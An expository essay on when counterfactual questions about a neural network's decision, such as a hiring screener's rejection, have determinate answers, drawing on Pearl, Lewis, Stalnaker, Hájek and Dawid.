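# When counterfactual questions about a neural network's decision have determinate answers

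## What a counterfactual question about a neural network asks

A counterfactual question asks what would have happened in a particular case if something in it had been different, such as whether a patient would have recovered without the drug. Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *From What Ifs to Insights*, trace the modern treatment to three people. The philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1973 that a counterfactual statement is true when its "then" part is true in the closest possible world where its "if" part is true. The statistician Donald Rubin defined causal effects in 1974 as differences between potential outcomes, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl later derived counterfactuals from systems of equations. Shmueli, Martens and colleagues define a counterfactual more simply, as an if-then statement whose "if" part did not happen and whose "then" part gives the outcome that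 would have followed.

People now ask counterfactual questions about neural networks, which are programs that turn an input into an output through a long chain of arithmetic, using constants learned from data. A patient goes through an illness only once, but anyone who has a network's file can copy it and run it on the same case any number of times. Rerunning the network helps a great deal with some counterfactual questions and very little with others, and people use the words "what if" for both kinds.

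### One rejected applicant

The answers matter in hiring. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software nearly all Fortune 500 companies use, must face class-action claims of discrimination. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, describe that ruling and report an audit of fourteen language models (networks that read and produce text) as hiring screeners. Each model received a real job posting and a fictitious candidate's profile, and had to reply with one word, "yes" to advance the candidate to a phone call or "no" to stop there.

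Suppose such a model answers "no". Someone who asks what would have made it "yes" may have any of these in mind:

- Another input. Would the answer have changed if the profile had carried a different name, or two more years of experience?
- Another internal state. Would it have changed if one component inside the network had produced the numbers that it produces for an applicant who gets through?
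- Another random draw. Many models pick their words partly by chance. Would a different draw have given "yes"?
- Another training set. Would the model have decided otherwise if its developer had left certain documents out of the training data?

Gao and colleagues asked the first kind of question about thousands of pairs of candidate profiles. The profiles in each pair differed only in the candidate's first and last name, and the names came from lists of distinctively Black and distinctively White names. With GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, the two decisions differed in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. Only the White-named candidate got through in 953 of these, and only the Black-named candidate in 443, a net gap of 2.12 percentage points in favor of White-named candidates. With Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model, the gap was 3.01 points in favor of Black-named candidates, but the name changed the decision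 in 3,643 pairs, or about 15%. The gap is therefore a poor guide to how often a name changes the decision. An applicant who wants to know whether their name changed the decision in their case needs the result for their own pair.

The same question can also be asked in reverse. Shmueli and colleagues point out that researchers in explainable AI usually start from the outcome they want and look for the change that would produce it, as in "if your résumé had mentioned Python, you would have got an interview". This amounts to searching through many questions about what a given change would do.

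### From the profile to the answer

How a network computes determines what a person can change in it and what they can hold fixed. Training produces constants called *weights*, which stay the same for every applicant. Text enters the network as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the network converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers.

Most current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer's computation as a series of additions to these vectors. The running vector at each token's position is its *residual stream*. The network consists of *layers*, each containing attention heads, which gather information from the current and earlier positions and write it into the current one, and a feedforward block, which works on the current position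 alone. Every component reads from the stream, computes something, and adds its result back, so early components can affect later ones through the stream. The numbers that a component outputs while it processes a given input are its *activations*. Unlike the weights, they differ from one applicant to the next. An experimenter can overwrite one component's activation in mid-computation and let the rest of the network carry on from there. Activation patching does this with values recorded in another run.

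After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the *logits*. A function called *softmax* turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the *temperature*, a setting the user or operator picks. Suppose "no" has a logit of 2 and "yes" a logit of 1, and ignore all other tokens. At T = 1 the probabilities are 73% for "no" and 27% for "yes". At T = 0.5 they are 88% and 12%, and at T = 2 they are 62% and 38%. As T falls towards zero, the probability of the top-scoring token approaches 100%. "Temperature zero" means that the program outputs that token. Gao and colleagues used this setting.

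At any higher temperature, the program *samples* each token, meaning that it draws one at random according to the computed probabilities. It then appends the token to the text and repeats the process. The draws come from a pseudo-random generator, and one starting number, the *seed*, determines the generator's entire sequence. The same weights, input, settings and seed therefore give the same answer, provided that the software and hardware repeat their arithmetic exactly.

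### Three levels of causal question

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts causal questions into three levels. *Association*, written P(y | x), concerns what seeing one thing tells an observer about another, such as whether the applicants the screener rejects tend to have short employment histories. A log of past decisions is enough to answer that. *Intervention*, written P(y | do(x)), concerns what happens when someone changes a thing, such as how often the screener would output "yes" if the operator replaced the name on every profile. Answering that takes an experiment, or assumptions that can stand in for one. A *counterfactual* question, written P(y_x | x′, y′), asks whether an applicant who had a given name and got a "no" would have gotten a "yes" under another name. In this notation, x is the imagined condition,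 and x′ and y′ are the actual facts.

Answers at a higher level determine the answers at the levels below it, but not the reverse. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2020), Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues proved that data from one level almost always fail to determine the answers at the next. Even a perfect clinical trial provides only second-level data because, as Pearl remarks, nobody can rerun the experiment on the patients who took the drug to see how they fare without it.

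Answers at the second and third levels can differ greatly, as in an example that Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, take from an earlier textbook. Someone offers a player $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly, and the player says "heads" and loses. The interventional effect of saying "tails" instead of "heads" is zero, because over many flips both calls win equally often, but in this flip "tails" would have won the player $10,000.

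### Working out a counterfactual

Pearl's approach needs a *structural causal model* to compute the third kind of answer. Bareinboim and colleagues define one as having four parts: background variables U, whose values come from factors outside the model; variables V inside the model; a function vᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ) for each variable in V, which computes it from its direct causes paᵢ and the background variables uᵢ that affect it; and a probability distribution over U. Intervening on a variable means replacing its function with a chosen value and leaving every other function unchanged.

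The bet needs only two inside variables, the guess G and the prize Y. The coin C is background, as is whatever made the player choose a side. The prize follows the rule Y = 10,000 if G = C, and 0 otherwise. The counterfactual then takes three steps:

1. Infer the noise from what happened (*abduction*). The player said "heads" and won nothing, so C must be tails.
2. Make the change (*action*). Set G to tails.
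3. Recompute (*prediction*). With C still tails, Y comes out at 10,000.

*A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) explains that without the second step, the procedure answers associational questions, and without the first, it answers interventional ones. In this example, a player who skips the first step learns only that "tails" wins half the time.

The coin is an easy case because the outcome reveals the noise completely. A screener that samples at temperature 1 is a harder case. Suppose the probability of "yes" is 27% for the actual profile and 55% for an altered one. One way to write the sampler as an equation is to draw a number U evenly between 0 and 1 and answer "yes" if U falls below the probability of "yes". The actual answer was "no", so U was at least 0.27. With the altered profile and the same U, the answer would be "yes" if U is below 0.55. The values from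 0.27 to 0.55 make up 0.28 / 0.73, or about 38%, of the range that remains. A fresh run on the altered profile would give "yes" 55% of the time. The two figures differ because the actual "no" rules out values of U below 0.27.

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) shows the same effect with a commuter choosing between two roads. A fresh trip on the second road has a 1/4 chance of good traffic. Once the commuter has met bad traffic on the first road, the chance that the second would have been clear that morning drops to 1/6, because bad traffic on one road suggests a bad day on both. The textbook describes the last step of the recipe as using the inferred noise "as the random seed" of the altered model. For a network, this description is almost literally true. If the operator kept the seed, U doesn't have to be inferred and the answer is certain. A draw of 0.35 would have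 given "yes" on the altered profile, and a draw of 0.80 would still have given "no".

The figure of 38% also depends on the equation chosen for the sampler. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, note that two models can give the same results for every intervention but different results for counterfactuals, so a sampler with identical probabilities but a different rule for turning noise into words may give a different figure. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) reach the same conclusion in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*.

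The rest of the model is much better known than it usually is in medicine or economics, where researchers have to guess at the functions. A network's code and weights specify its mechanisms in full, and Bareinboim and colleagues observe that anyone who has the mechanisms can "read off" any causal information by simulating them.

### This run, or runs in general

"Would the model have said yes?" can refer either to the *factual run*, the computation that produced the decision, or to the distribution of answers the model gives over many seeds. In the example above, changing the profile raises the share of "yes" answers from 27% to 55%. Anyone with access to the model can estimate that shift by running each profile a thousand times, with a standard error of about one and a half percentage points for each figure. But these are new runs, and Ravfogel and colleagues stress that interventions yield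 only fresh, unrelated samples and do not show what the original output would have been.

An auditor who wants to know how a screener treats applicants in general needs the distribution over fresh runs, but a rejected applicant in court may need the result for the run that took place. Pearl describes the civil standard as a "but for" test, under which the defendant is liable if, more likely than not, the injury would not have occurred without the defendant's action. If only the name on the profile is changed, the 55% from fresh runs passes this test, while the 38% for the run that took place fails it.

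At temperature zero, the distinction disappears because the answer involves no random draw. A single *rerun* (a repeat of the factual run with the same weights, seed and input, except here for the changed name) answers both questions. Each pair in the hiring audit therefore gives information about one candidate as well as contributing to an average.

### What the question has to specify

A *specification* is a full statement of what the questioner changes, what they hold fixed and what they read out. For the rejected applicant, the questioner might change the first and last name on the profile to another specific name. They would keep the weights, the job posting, the rest of the profile, the instructions, the temperature and the random draws the same, and read out the one-word answer.

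The last item is easy to overlook. Suppose a new name raises the probability of "yes" from 10% to 40%. At temperature zero the answer is "no" both times, so the new name changes the probability but not the decision. What to hold fixed depends on the kind of change. If the change is to the training set, the list has to include the network's starting weights and the order of the training examples, since either can affect the trained network.

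Most questions people ask leave some of this unsaid, often harmlessly. A question has a *determinate answer* if every reasonable way of filling in the missing details gives the same answer. For example, "Would this applicant have got through if the name had suggested another race?" leaves the name unspecified. If the screener would reject the applicant under every reasonable choice of name, the answer is a determinate no. If the applicant would get through under half of those names, the question has no determinate answer until someone picks a name or a rule for averaging over names.

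A question is *testable* if somebody could carry out a procedure whose result might show a proposed answer to be wrong. Testability doesn't guarantee a determinate answer. Each version of the question about race can be tested with one rerun, even when the versions disagree and the question as asked has no single answer. A question about training data can also have a determinate answer without being testable. If a specification fixes every document, starting weight and seed, exactly one network and one decision would have resulted, but the developer may have deleted part of the data or be unable to pay for a second training run.

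## How a counterfactual can fail to have a determinate answer

Stalnaker (1968), in *A Theory of Conditionals*, began with a test for whether to believe a conditional. You add the "if" part to your beliefs, adjust the rest just enough to avoid a contradiction, and check whether the "then" part holds. To define when a conditional is true, Stalnaker replaced the stock of beliefs with a *possible world*, a complete way that things could be. A selection function f takes the "if" part A and a starting world w, and returns one world where A is true and that otherwise differs as little as possible from w. "If A, then B" is true at w when B is true at f(A, w).

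The answer depends on what "minimally" means. Lewis pointed out that nobody can change one fact and keep all the others. In a world where Caesar never crosses the Rubicon, something else has to differ, perhaps his ambitions or the orders he gave that day. So Lewis considered worlds that differ from ours no more than necessary. On his account, "if A, then C" is true when some world with both A and C is closer to ours than any world with A but without C. When there are closest worlds with A, this means C must hold in all of them.

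### Ties between worlds

Lewis tested the two accounts on the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian. If they had been compatriots, would both have been French, or both Italian? Neither possibility seems closer to the actual world. Stalnaker's function has to return a single world, so one answer must be true and the other false. On Lewis's account both answers are false, because the two men are both French in some of the closest worlds and both Italian in others, but it is still true that they would have been either both French or both Italian.

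The principle in dispute is *conditional excluded middle*: for any possible A, either "if A, B" or "if A, not B" is true. Stalnaker accepted it and Lewis rejected it. Ordinary speech seems to favor Stalnaker, who observed that people contradict "If Kennedy were alive today, we wouldn't be in this Vietnam mess" by insisting that we would. Todd, Rabern and Schwarz, in *Illusions of Commutativity*, describe the general pattern, in which denying "if A, would C" appears to mean the same as asserting "if A, would not C". *Talking about worlds* notes that even Lewis conceded that it sounds contradictory to deny both that Bizet would have been Italian and that he would not have been.

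In his defense, Lewis argued that English speakers can also deny a "would" with a "might", as in "If the composers had been compatriots, they might not have been French." He defined "if A, might C" to mean that "if A, would not C" is false. *Talking about worlds* shows why this definition conflicts with conditional excluded middle. Suppose a coin might have landed heads. By Lewis's definition, it is false that the coin would not have landed heads, so by conditional excluded middle, it would have landed heads. "Might" would then imply "would", which is absurd, so anyone who keeps conditional excluded middle needs a different account of "might".

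Hájek's *Most Counterfactuals are False* quotes Stalnaker's later description of two arguments over a coin. In the first, Tweedledee and Tweedledum toss a fair coin, and somebody runs off with it before they can see the result. One is certain that it landed heads, the other tails, and one of them is right. In the second, the coin disappears before the toss, and they argue over how it would have landed. Stalnaker saw little reason to think that one of them must be right in this case.

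That verdict doesn't fit a function that always picks one world. In 1981 Stalnaker therefore let the choice among equally close worlds be arbitrary. A statement counts as true if it comes out true on every choice, false if it comes out false on every choice, and indeterminate otherwise. This method is called *supervaluation*. It preserves conditional excluded middle, because "either it would have landed heads or it would have landed tails" comes out true on every choice, even though neither half does. The accounts differ as follows for a fair coin that nobody tossed:

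| If someone had tossed the coin… | Stalnaker in 1968 | Stalnaker in 1981 | Lewis |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It would have landed heads" | True or false, depending on the world selected | Indeterminate | False |
| "It would have landed heads or tails" | True | True | True |
| "Either it would have landed heads, or it would have landed tails" | True | True | False |

The definition of a determinate answer given earlier works like supervaluation, but it uses reasonable ways of filling in the question instead of equally close worlds. Whether "false" or "indeterminate" is the better label makes little difference to a rejected applicant, because if the case is like the untossed coin, no one can tell the applicant "you would have got through" or "you would still have failed" under either label.

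### The argument that most "would" statements are false

The philosopher Alan Hájek thinks that the coin is typical and that most of the "would" statements people make are false. One of his arguments is that a high chance never makes a "would" statement true, however high it is. Suppose a high enough chance did make such a statement true, and imagine tossing a coin 100 million times with a one-in-a-million chance of tails on each toss. Each toss would land heads, so all of them would. But the chance of all heads is only about 4 in 10⁴⁴, so by the same reasoning the tosses would not all land heads, which is a contradiction. If physics is indeterministic, Hájek's conclusion affects nearly every "would" statement about the physical world. For example, someone who jumped would almost certainly come down, but quantum mechanics leaves a minute chance that they wouldn't.

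Another argument does not depend on chance. Imagine a thin glass that breaks if someone strikes it anywhere except on one small, tough spot. According to Hájek, "If someone had struck the glass, it would have broken" is false because the blow might have landed on that spot. In *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* (2025), Hájek quotes the philosopher Dorothy Edgington making the same point about coins. Even if coin tossing is deterministic, the supposition that you tossed the coin does not imply an outcome unless it also specifies exactly how you tossed it.

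Defenders of everyday counterfactuals have several replies. Lewis held that a freakish coincidence, which he called a *quasi-miracle*, makes a world less similar to ours, so the worlds where the jumper floats away are not among the closest. Williams (2007) found the case against Lewis's original account strong and proposed a revised measure of closeness that favors worlds whose chance outcomes look typical. Hájek objects that both versions imply a gambler's fallacy. If twenty heads in a row is freakish enough to count and nineteen is not, then a coin that had landed heads nineteen times would have to land tails next.

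In *A Probabilistic Semantics for Counterfactuals*, Leitgeb (2009) counts a counterfactual as true when the "then" part has a high probability given the "if" part. This allows for exceptions, so the counterfactual about the jumper is true. But with any fixed threshold below certainty, joining true counterfactuals with "and" can produce a false one, as in the example of the 100 million tosses.

Others say that the truth of a counterfactual depends on the conversation. On this view, "If I jumped, I would come down" is true in ordinary talk, which ignores quantum mechanics, but false in a physics seminar. Similarly, a host who says "all the beer is in the fridge" means only the beer for the party. Hájek replies that the host can still maintain that the remark was true once the talk turns to all the beer in the world, but a person who learns about the chance of not coming down feels pressure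 to take the claim back. Schwarz, in *Paper on unspecific antecedents*, argues that Hájek's own theory can't explain how people understand vague "if" clauses, and suggests that a better explanation might somewhat weaken the case for scepticism.

Hájek accepts the everyday use of counterfactuals because most are close enough to true, as is the claim that France is hexagonal. The exact version of a counterfactual states a probability. For example, if someone had tossed a fair coin, it would have had a 50% chance of landing heads. The 55% figure for fresh runs of the screener on an altered profile is such a probability, and it is well defined even though the claim that the screener would have output "yes" is not.

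### Three sources of indeterminacy

These disputes involve three separate problems. Leitgeb distinguishes cases where the world is chancy from cases where the "if" part is underspecified. Stalnaker adds that all the facts, together with the logic of conditionals, may not settle which world differs least from ours. All three problems can arise with a hiring screener.

A counterfactual can lack a determinate answer when its "if" part can come true in several ways that lead to different outputs. Suppose the screener runs at temperature zero and, for a certain profile, outputs "no" with up to five years of experience and "yes" with six or more. The applicant has three. "Would I have got through with more experience?" has no determinate answer, because four years would not have been enough and eight would. Considering only the smallest change gives the answer "no", but it also implies that if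 the applicant had had more experience, they would have had the least possible amount more, perhaps a single month. Hájek raises this objection against Lewis, whose ranking seems to imply that if a person had been at least seven feet tall, they would have been exactly seven feet tall.

*Genuine chance.* Suppose instead that the screener samples at temperature 1 and takes a new seed for every run from a device that measures physical noise. The applicant asks whether an extra run on an altered profile would have produced a "yes". The probability of a "yes" is 55%, but no draw took place. If the noise is truly random, nothing determines what the draw would have been. Whether the original run would have produced a "yes" on the altered profile, with its recorded draw held fixed, is a different question.

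A counterfactual can lack a determinate answer when there is no agreed measure of which alternative is closest to the actual case. Suppose an applicant called Emily, who lists her captaincy of a women's chess team, asks what a screener would have decided if she had been a man called Greg. Changing only the name alters the fewest words but leaves a man captaining a women's team. Changing the team as well alters more words but gives a more believable profile. The screener may answer "no" to one version and "yes" to the other. The philosopher W. V. Quine gave a similar example about Caesar fighting in Korea. Caesar would have used catapults if we hold his actual weapons fixed, and nuclear weapons if we hold fixed his readiness to use the strongest ones available.

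Lewis did try to define closeness, after an objection from the philosopher Kit Fine. It seems true that if President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a holocaust. But a world in which the button fails and life goes on is much more like ours. In 1979 Lewis replied that closeness depends first on avoiding large, widespread breaches of natural law, then on matching actual history exactly over as much of space and time as possible, and then on avoiding small breaches. Approximate resemblance counts for little or nothing. Hájek found an odd consequence. If he had snapped his fingers at some time last year, then on this ranking he would have done so at the last possible moment, because that preserves the most history. A ranking based on laws of nature and matching histories is also little help in choosing between two versions of Greg's profile, so researchers who search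 for the smallest change to an input have to choose their own distance measure.

### What a deterministic network settles

A counterfactual question about a network can lack a determinate answer even if the network computes deterministically. Let x be a complete description of a run, including the weights, the whole input, the settings and the seed, and let F(x) be the output. Determinism means that every x has exactly one F(x), which removes only the problem of chance. The "if" part of a question usually still fits a whole set S of descriptions. A measure of closeness, d, narrows S to a smaller set S_d, but determinism doesn't settle which measure to use. The answer is determinate if F gives the same output everywhere in S_d for every reasonable choice of d.

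If the questioner forgot to say which seed to use, the "if" part of the question is incomplete in the way Edgington describes, and naming the seed completes it.

An imprecise "if" part is also much easier to deal with for a network than for a coin or a glass. Nobody can try every way of tossing a coin, but the operator can run the screener on the same profile with every whole number of years from zero to forty and find that the screener's answer changes between five and six. The original question still has no single answer, but the applicant now knows what the answer depends on. To report a percentage instead, the operator would have to decide how much weight to give each number of years.

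### Treating the "if" part as a manipulation

Interventionists, most prominently Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward, treat the "if" part of a counterfactual as a manipulation of a variable instead of ranking whole worlds. For Woodward, an intervention on X with respect to an outcome Y must set X's value by overriding its usual causes, affect Y only through X, and be independent of Y's other causes. Pearl's equivalent, within a model, is to replace one equation. In the Nixon case, the intervention sets the button to "pressed" and leaves the wiring alone, so the world in which the wiring fails is not a candidate.

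As Weinberger (2022) explains in *Comparing Rubin and Pearl's causal modelling frameworks*, Galles and Pearl proved in 1998 that closeness can be defined through interventions without adding any restrictions to Lewis's framework. Lewis could not have accepted that definition, because he wanted to explain causation in terms of counterfactuals, not the reverse. Someone studying a network doesn't share that aim, and the code already supplies the equations. The instruction "Replace 'Emily' with 'Greg' and leave every other character as it is" describes exactly one new input. No choice of d is needed, because the instruction specifies what stays fixed.

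But someone still has to decide that this is the manipulation the applicant was asking about. A variable can also be ambiguous because different ways of setting it have different effects. Weinberger gives the example of a job program that helps people who volunteer for it but not people who resent having to attend. Pearl responds by rejecting any model that predicts the same benefit for both groups. Researchers who follow Rubin more often tie each outcome to one particular treatment, which requires fewer assumptions but tells them less about other ways of getting people into the program. For a screener, "years of experience" has the same ambiguity. Someone could raise it by editing a number in the summary, adding a job or moving a start date, and the network may respond differently to each.

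Counterfactuals about race and gender are even harder. Pearl allows interventions on gender if we can at least imagine a way to manipulate it, and Weinberger considers it debatable whether we can. Gao and colleagues avoided this difficulty in their hiring audit by manipulating names. Their results are therefore determinate answers about names, and using them as answers about race requires a further argument about what the names convey to the model.

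The statistician Philip Dawid objects to comparing one patient's outcomes under two treatments, even when the manipulation is specified, because nobody can observe both outcomes.

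## The objection that outcomes in two worlds can never be compared

Dawid (2000), in *Causal inference without counterfactuals*, argued that such comparisons rest on assumptions nobody can check. Write Y(1) for a patient's outcome with a drug and Y(0) for the same patient's outcome without it. The *joint distribution* of Y(1) and Y(0) gives the share of patients with each pair of outcomes, such as recovery with the drug but not without it. The argument against relying on it has four steps:

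1. On any one occasion a patient either takes the drug or doesn't, so nobody ever sees both Y(1) and Y(0) for that patient.
2. Data can therefore show how often patients recover with the drug and how often they recover without it, but no data bear on how the two outcomes go together in the same patient.
3. Models that no observation can tell apart should lead to the same conclusions. Dawid called this principle Jeffreys's Law.
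4. A conclusion that depends on the joint distribution violates the principle, because it changes with an untestable assumption. Dawid called such conclusions metaphysical.

### One trial, many explanations

Suppose researchers assign a drug at random, and half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover. The drug may do nothing. It may change the outcome for everyone, curing half of the patients and preventing the other half from recovering. Or a patient's outcome with the drug may be unrelated to their outcome without it.

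| How a patient responds | Drug affects nobody | Outcomes unrelated | Drug affects everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers with or without the drug | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Recovers only with the drug (helped) | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Recovers only without the drug (harmed) | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Doesn't recover either way | 50% | 25% | 0% |

In every column, half of the patients recover with the drug and half without it, so even an enormous trial could not distinguish the three. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, describe the whole range with one number, ξ, the share of patients whose outcome the drug changes. In this trial ξ can be anything from 0 to 1. For a patient who took the drug and recovered, the probability that they would not have recovered without it also equals ξ, so the trial does not limit that probability.

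The limits are tighter when the two rates differ. Suppose an outcome occurs at rate p after some exposure and at a lower rate q without it. Among people who had both the exposure and the outcome, the share who would have avoided the outcome without the exposure is at least 1 − q/p and at most (1 − q)/p, or 100% if that is smaller. So if an exposure more than doubles the risk of a disease, more than half of the exposed people who have the disease would not have developed it without the exposure. A civil court might then conclude that the exposure probably caused a particular person's disease, although nearly half of those people might have become ill anyway. A smaller increase in risk does not show that the share is below half.

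These formulas also apply to the hiring screener that samples at temperature 1. It outputs "no" 73% of the time on the actual profile and 45% of the time on the altered one. Given only those percentages, the probability that the altered profile would have turned this applicant's "no" into a "yes" is between 38% and 75%. The 38% computed earlier, using one particular equation for the sampler, is the lowest value in that range.

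Dawid called a table of both outcomes, Y(1) and Y(0), for every patient a "metaphysical array". The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) agrees that data cannot falsify nontrivial statements about the joint distribution of the two outcomes, but notes that data can falsify statements about either outcome alone.

### Hypotheticals and counterfactuals

Dawid accepts some "what if" questions. Someone with a headache may ask, "Will it help if I take aspirin?" This is a *hypothetical* question, because the person hasn't yet decided and nothing they suppose conflicts with a known fact. To answer it, they need to know the chance of relief with aspirin and the chance without it. They don't need to know how the two outcomes are related.

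After taking the aspirin and recovering, the same person may ask, "Is it because I took aspirin?" To answer, they have to imagine not having taken it, contrary to what they know, and compare the imagined outcome with the actual one. Dawid reserves the word *counterfactual* for this kind of question.

Dawid and Musio illustrate the difference with a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Pfizer's drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. One example is Juanita, who took 80 mg a day for three years and developed the disease. Before she started, she could have compared the risks with and without the drug. Afterwards, she knows that she took it and that she has diabetes, and she is uncertain only about whether the drug caused the disease. Dawid and Musio accept that nobody can pose this question without counterfactuals, but regard the answer as partly arbitrary.

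The operator of a hiring screener who is deciding whether to remove names from future profiles is asking a hypothetical question, while a rejected applicant who wants to know whether they would have gotten an interview with a different name is asking a counterfactual one.

### Pearl's reply

Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, replied that counterfactuals have as much empirical content as scientific laws. According to Ohm's law, the voltage across a resistor is proportional to the current, so if the current had been twice as large, the voltage would have been too. Nobody can pass two different currents through one resistor at the same moment, but physicists can test the law by changing the current and measuring again.

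Pearl also derived the joint distribution from an ordinary equation, y = f(x, u), where x is the treatment, y is the outcome and u is everything else that could affect the outcome. For any fixed u, y can depend on x in only four ways, called *response types*, which match the rows of the table above. The probability of each type is the total probability of the values of u that produce it, so a distribution over u gives a joint distribution of Y(1) and Y(0).

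Dawid called it fatalistic to suppose that patients have a fixed response to a treatment they never receive. Pearl answered that u describes more than the person. It includes all the biological, psychological and even spiritual factors that might affect the reaction, before and after the treatment.

Pearl then argued that Dawid's warning about untestable assumptions is "either empty or self-contradictory". If a conclusion has no practical consequences, a wrong assumption behind it does no harm, so the warning is empty. If it has practical consequences, people can use them to test the assumption, which contradicts the claim that it is untestable.

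Pearl's main example was the aspirin question, written in symbols as P(Y(0) = headache | took aspirin, headache gone). He interprets this as the probability that aspirin will help the same person with their next headache, given that it worked last time. Researchers could follow people through many headaches and check whether those who recovered once after taking aspirin benefit from it more than average later. The test works only if a person's characteristics stay the same over time, an assumption Pearl considers testable in principle.

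### What repeated trials can show

Pearl's dilemma leaves out conclusions that have practical consequences but can't be checked against them. If a court had ordered Pfizer to compensate Juanita, that would have been a practical consequence, but nothing that happened afterwards would have shown whether she would have developed diabetes without the drug.

The repeated trials have a different weakness. Suppose people's headaches clear up half of the time, with or without aspirin. If each person has a permanent response type, researchers can find it by observing one headache with aspirin and one without. But if a person's type varies at random from one headache to the next, everyone recovers from about half of their headaches in either condition. Those records are equally consistent with aspirin doing nothing and with aspirin curing half of the headaches and prolonging the rest, so each person's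 records have the same ambiguity as the original trial.

Dawid and Musio think that responses normally vary in this way, because otherwise a person would react identically every time they received the same treatment. Pearl's answer to the charge of fatalism makes the problem worse, because if u includes everything that might affect the reaction before and after treatment, the same u will probably never occur twice.

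Trials that give each participant both treatments provide some evidence. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (Dawid and Senn, 2023) describes a study in which Shumaker and Metzler gave each participant two formulations of a drug, twice each, and compared how much of the drug reached the blood. They found no evidence that the ratio between the formulations differed from person to person. The average ratio was a better guide to an individual's ratio than that individual's own measurements, which suggests that most of the apparent differences between people were variation between occasions. The study compared only two similar products, and other drugs may well have stable individual effects, which Pearl's test can find.

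### Which counterfactuals experiments can settle

Some questions about unobserved outcomes can be answered from data. Dawid and Musio show how to calculate what share of the people who avoided a drug would have recovered with it. Suppose that in a trial 60% of people recover with the drug. Outside the trial, half of people choose to take it, and 80% of those recover. People who choose the drug therefore account for 40 of the 60 percentage points, and people who avoid it must account for the other 20. Since those who avoid it are half of the population, 40% of them would have recovered with the drug.

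*What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, by Ilya Shpitser and Pearl (2007), gives a general method that starts from a diagram of which variables affect which. The method either expresses the probability of a counterfactual in terms of experimental results or establishes that no experiments determine it. For example, experiments can't determine the joint distribution of one outcome under two treatments.

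Data can still narrow the possibilities, and the debate resumed over how much use that is. Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, imagine a trial in which men and women respond identically: 49% recover with the drug and 21% without it. When patients choose for themselves, 70% of each sex take the drug. Among men, 70% of those who take it recover, and so do 70% of those who avoid it. The response types of the men then follow from simple arithmetic:

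- Men who chose the drug and recovered are 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of all men. The trial shows that only 49% of men recover with the drug, so no man who avoided it would have recovered with it.
- Men who avoided the drug and recovered are 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of all men. Only 21% of men recover without the drug, so no man who chose it would have recovered without it.
- The drug therefore helps 49% of men and harms 21%.

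Among women, 27% of those who took the drug recovered, compared with 70% of those who avoided it. By the same reasoning, the drug helps 28% of women and harms none. Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should take it without hesitation but that a man has a serious risk to consider.

The numbers in this example are unusually favorable. With the same trial results but different choices by patients, Dawid and Senn could say only that the drug helps between 28% and 40% of patients and harms between 0% and 12%. They also doubt that researchers can combine the two sources of data, because trial participants and ordinary patients would have to be alike, even in which treatment they want. They cite TARGET, a large arthritis study whose two parts had nearly identical designs. The patients in the two parts still differed markedly at the start, and outcomes for patients on the same drug differed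 between the parts.

Dawid and Senn object mainly to using the results. Suppose a doctor gives the drug only when the chance of benefit is more than three times the chance of harm. Men would go without it, because their 49% chance of benefit is less than three times their 21% chance of harm, and their recovery rate would be 21% instead of 49%. Dawid and Senn call the approach "dangerously misguided". If the doctor knew which men wanted the drug, ordinary decision theory would be enough. The doctor would give it only to the men who wanted it, and 70% of men would recover.

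*Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) similarly concludes that, for treatments where the outcome is death, more people in general die under the policy the counterfactual approach recommends. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) adds a proof that, given the same information, counterfactual and interventionist analyses always agree on whether there is harm. On this account, Mueller and Pearl's analysis seemed to detect more only because it used data on patients' own choices, which they had left out of the interventionist analysis.

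The case against counterfactuals is strong for a doctor choosing treatments so that as many patients as possible recover. But it doesn't help Juanita or the rejected applicant, who want to know what caused something that has already happened.

### Choosing a link between the worlds

De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, accepts that many counterfactual assumptions are unfalsifiable and proposes that analysts make their choice explicit. In De Lara's example, patients who receive a dose t have an average health score of 10 sin(πt/14), and individual scores vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. Alice received a dose of 4 and scored 5, about 2.8 points below the average of 7.8. The average for a dose of 6 is 9.7. What would Alice have scored with that dose? Three models give different answers:

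- If Alice stays equally far below average, she scores 6.9.
- If her distance from the average changes sign, so that she ends up equally far above it, she scores 12.6.
- If her distances at the two doses are only partly related, her score is uncertain. With De Lara's settings, it centers on about 8.0.

All three models predict the same results for every possible trial. They differ only in their *coupling*, the rule that links the random part of the actual case to the random part of the imagined one. In De Lara's *canonical representation*, the analyst first fits the distribution of scores at each dose, which a trial can check, and then picks a coupling, which no trial can check. The analyst can therefore report 6.9, 12.6 and 8.0 side by side, with the coupling assumed for each.

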